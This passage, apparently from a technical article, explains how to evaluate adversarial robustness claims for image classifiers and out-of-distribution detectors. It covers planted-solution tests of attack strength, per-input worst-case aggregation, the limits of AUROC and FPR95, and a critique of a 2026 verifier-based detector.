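A warning doesn't prove a robustness figure is wrong. When Pintor and colleagues examined six well-regarded robust models, an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image still failed on some images for every model. They called all six evaluations unreliable but didn't produce better attacks that lowered the published figures.

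### Planting an input for the attack to find

The checks so far look for signs that an attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests the attack directly by giving it a problem that has a known solution.

To check that an attack is strong enough, the tester plants adversarial inputs and sees whether the attack finds them. For each test image, the tester samples some slightly altered copies well inside the attack's budget and others at its edge, then keeps the classifier's feature layers and trains a new last layer to separate the two groups. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge copy is an adversarial input within the budget. The tester then runs the original attack on this modified classifier. The attack fails the test if it finds an adversarial input for fewer than 95% of the images. The tester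 also tries about as many random guesses as the attack takes steps, because a test that random guessing can pass is too easy.

Testing an attack on a detector requires two versions of the artificial problem. In the regular version, the detector accepts all the edge copies, and the attack has to find an unflagged misclassification. But the detector may flag almost nothing in this problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version uses only edge copies that the detector flags, and the attack has to find a flagged misclassification. An attack that passes both versions has probably taken the detector into account.

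The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. One of these was the attack on Yang and colleagues' detector. It ignored the detector, so it found only 26% of the planted inputs in one version of the test and 63% in the other. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that found 99% of them, and it reduced the system's robust accuracy from a claimed 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted problem can't reveal this flaw because the modified classifier labels every image correctly before the attack.

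A tester can build a similar problem for accepted OOD inputs without training a new layer. The tester starts with an ID image that the detector accepts and changes it within the budget until the detector flags it. The original image is within the budget of the flagged one, so there is at least one accepted input for an attack to find. If an attack starting from the flagged image can't find one, it is too weak to test the detector. Success is less informative, because real OOD images may be harder starting points.

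### What averaging over attacks hides

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on 1,000 inputs. Each attack evades the detector on 300 inputs, with some overlap, and at least one attack succeeds on 700. The mean evasion rate and the best single attack's rate are both 30%, but an attacker who picks the best attack for each input succeeds on 70%.

If $s_a(x)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ inputs

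$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\max_a s_a(x)\;\ge\;\max_a\frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x)$$

The left side is the rate to report. The three separate rates don't determine it, because they are consistent with any value from 30% to 90%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting it even though the strongest single attack's rate is often close to it in practice.

The choice of attack can greatly affect how robust a detector appears. Pintor and colleagues tested one of their detectors with two versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The versions differed in their loss function. The defence handled 3% of images correctly under one version and 68% under the other. The average, 35.5%, is far from both results and greatly overstates the defence's robustness.

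The 70% figure assumes that the attacker can check each version privately before submitting one. An attacker with the detector's parameters can do this, but one without them may have to try each version on the real system.

When a detector uses randomness, the tester should choose the attack's best input first and then score it with fresh random numbers. Otherwise, a lucky pass can count as a successful attack. An input with a 5% chance of passing on any given run has about a 92% chance of passing at least once in 50 runs, but the detector will still flag it 95% of the time when the attacker submits it.

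### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Goal it suits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Joint success rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Hidden misclassification | Whether the classifier or the detector stopped the failed attacks |
| FPR95 on attacked OOD inputs | Accepted OOD input | Results at stricter or looser thresholds |
| Robust AUROC | Comparing detectors before choosing a threshold | How many attacks the detector catches at the threshold in use |

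A defender deciding which part to improve needs the attack's separate success rates against the classifier and the detector, as well as the joint rate. As Bryniarski and colleagues point out, a joint success rate of 94% could mean that the attack fooled the classifier on 94% of inputs and the detector caught none of them, or that the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught 6%.

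A result at one threshold may not hold at another. Against the honeypot detector at a budget of 0.01, the selective and orthogonal attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues both succeeded almost every time at a 5% false-alarm rate. At 50%, the orthogonal attack still succeeded 93% of the time, but the selective attack succeeded only 50.5% of the time. No one would deploy a detector with that many false alarms, but the comparison shows that the orthogonal attack got much further past the threshold. FPR95 is also measured at a single threshold, so a defender who can tolerate only 1% false alarms will accept more attacked inputs than FPR95 indicates.

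Robust AUROC can be the most misleading of the three. In one test described below, a detector had an AUROC of 64.54% under attack but caught only 2.73% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of all images at random. The attacked images scored as less normal than most clean ones, which kept AUROC above 50%, but few scored abnormal enough to be flagged.

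### A roadmap and its last level

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing for OOD detectors:

1. Use strong attacks, with settings that don't weaken them. They advise against FGSM.
2. Go beyond a small network trained on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet.
3. Develop a strategy against the attack, bearing in mind that attackers can approximate gradients with methods such as BPDA.
4. Test against adaptive attacks, or against OOD inputs changed to look normal.

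They ask every designer to complete at least level 1, even if the detector has another purpose. They included level 4 for completeness and don't believe it is the ultimate goal of OOD detection.

In their results, FGSM exposed the Mahalanobis detector's weakness on ImageNet when PGD did not, so FGSM is worth keeping at level 1. At level 2, their results table lists each detector with the same AUROC, to two decimal places, on a Swin-T network trained on ImageNet and on a small ResNet trained on 200 ImageNet classes. This is probably a copying error, so the table is weak evidence of how the detectors perform on Swin-T.

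*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* takes nearly the opposite view of the levels. It says that tests with attacks that ignore the defence are of very limited use, and it sees no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

The disagreement mostly disappears if the test has to match the claim. A company that sells a detector for broken cameras and unfamiliar objects, and claims no security, needs varied natural OOD data and a threshold that holds in use, but it doesn't need an adaptive test. If the company claims that the detector catches known attacks on classifiers, it needs tests at levels 1 and 2. If it claims that the detector withstands attackers, or calls it "robust" without qualification, only level 4 tests the claim. Lorenz and colleagues are therefore right that not every OOD detector needs to survive an adaptive attack, but a designer can't use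 that argument to defend a security claim.

Even when a detector faces no attacker, an attack can be a better test than random inputs if the designer claims that the detector will practically never miss a certain kind of fault. If the detector fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attack searches for it directly.

### A detector from November 2026

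*Learning to Verify* shows how much of this procedure a careful recent paper follows. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on images that fool the classifier and challenge the verifier. The detector flags an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose. During training, patterns of internal activity called signatures help make the attacked images resemble ordinary members of the wrong class.

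The designers set a threshold for each predicted class using a separate 15% of the training data, which gave 5.13% to 5.55% false alarms on test images. All the main attacks targeted the classifier and verifier together. The designers checked that every attacked image they kept was within its budget and fooled the classifier, and reported that the attacks fooled it at least 96.4% of the time. They also attacked each competing detector on its own score. On CIFAR-10, the energy detector accepted 99.27% of the attacked images and maximum softmax probability accepted 99.37%, so the attack works against weak detectors. When the designers trained the verifier without attacked images, the share of attacked images it accepted rose from 53.80% to 99.80% in a similar test, so training on attacked images provides most of the protection.

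The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that the verifier accepted. AA+Refine starts from AutoAttack images and then runs PGD on the classifier and verifier together.

| Attack | Budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.23 | 56.90 | 51.30 |
| AutoPGD | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.50 | 56.80 | 51.20 |
| AA+Refine | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.10 | 55.97 | 51.33 |
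| CW | $L_2$, 3.0 | 95.63 | 94.53 | 37.60 |

On CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUROC against PGD was 79.10%, but it caught only 38.83% of PGD images at a 5% false-alarm rate and 21.53% at 1%. The AUROC of 64.54% above is for the CW attack on the same dataset. The paper reports all these figures, so readers don't have to rely on AUROC.

It doesn't vary the budget, double the number of steps, report random restarts or compare the attacks with one that uses only queries. It also gives no value of $\lambda$ for the test attacks and doesn't combine the attacks to find the worst result for each image. The three $L_\infty$ attacks all follow gradients of the same two networks, so their close agreement is weak evidence that no better attack exists. Each attack aimed for one preassigned wrong class, whereas an attacker who would accept any wrong class could try all nine.

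Without a budget curve, the CW results are harder to interpret. The paper attributes the verifier's weakness under this attack to the different kind of change, but the size of the change may also matter. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have 3,072 pixel values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of only about 1.74. The CW budget of 3.0 therefore includes every change the other attacks could make, and many larger ones. STL-10 images have 27,648 pixel values at their original size, so the same change to each gives a distance of about 5.2, well beyond the CW budget. This may explain why CW did much better than the other attacks on the first two datasets and worse on the third. Running PGD and CW at several budgets of each kind would show how much of the difference comes from the size of the change.
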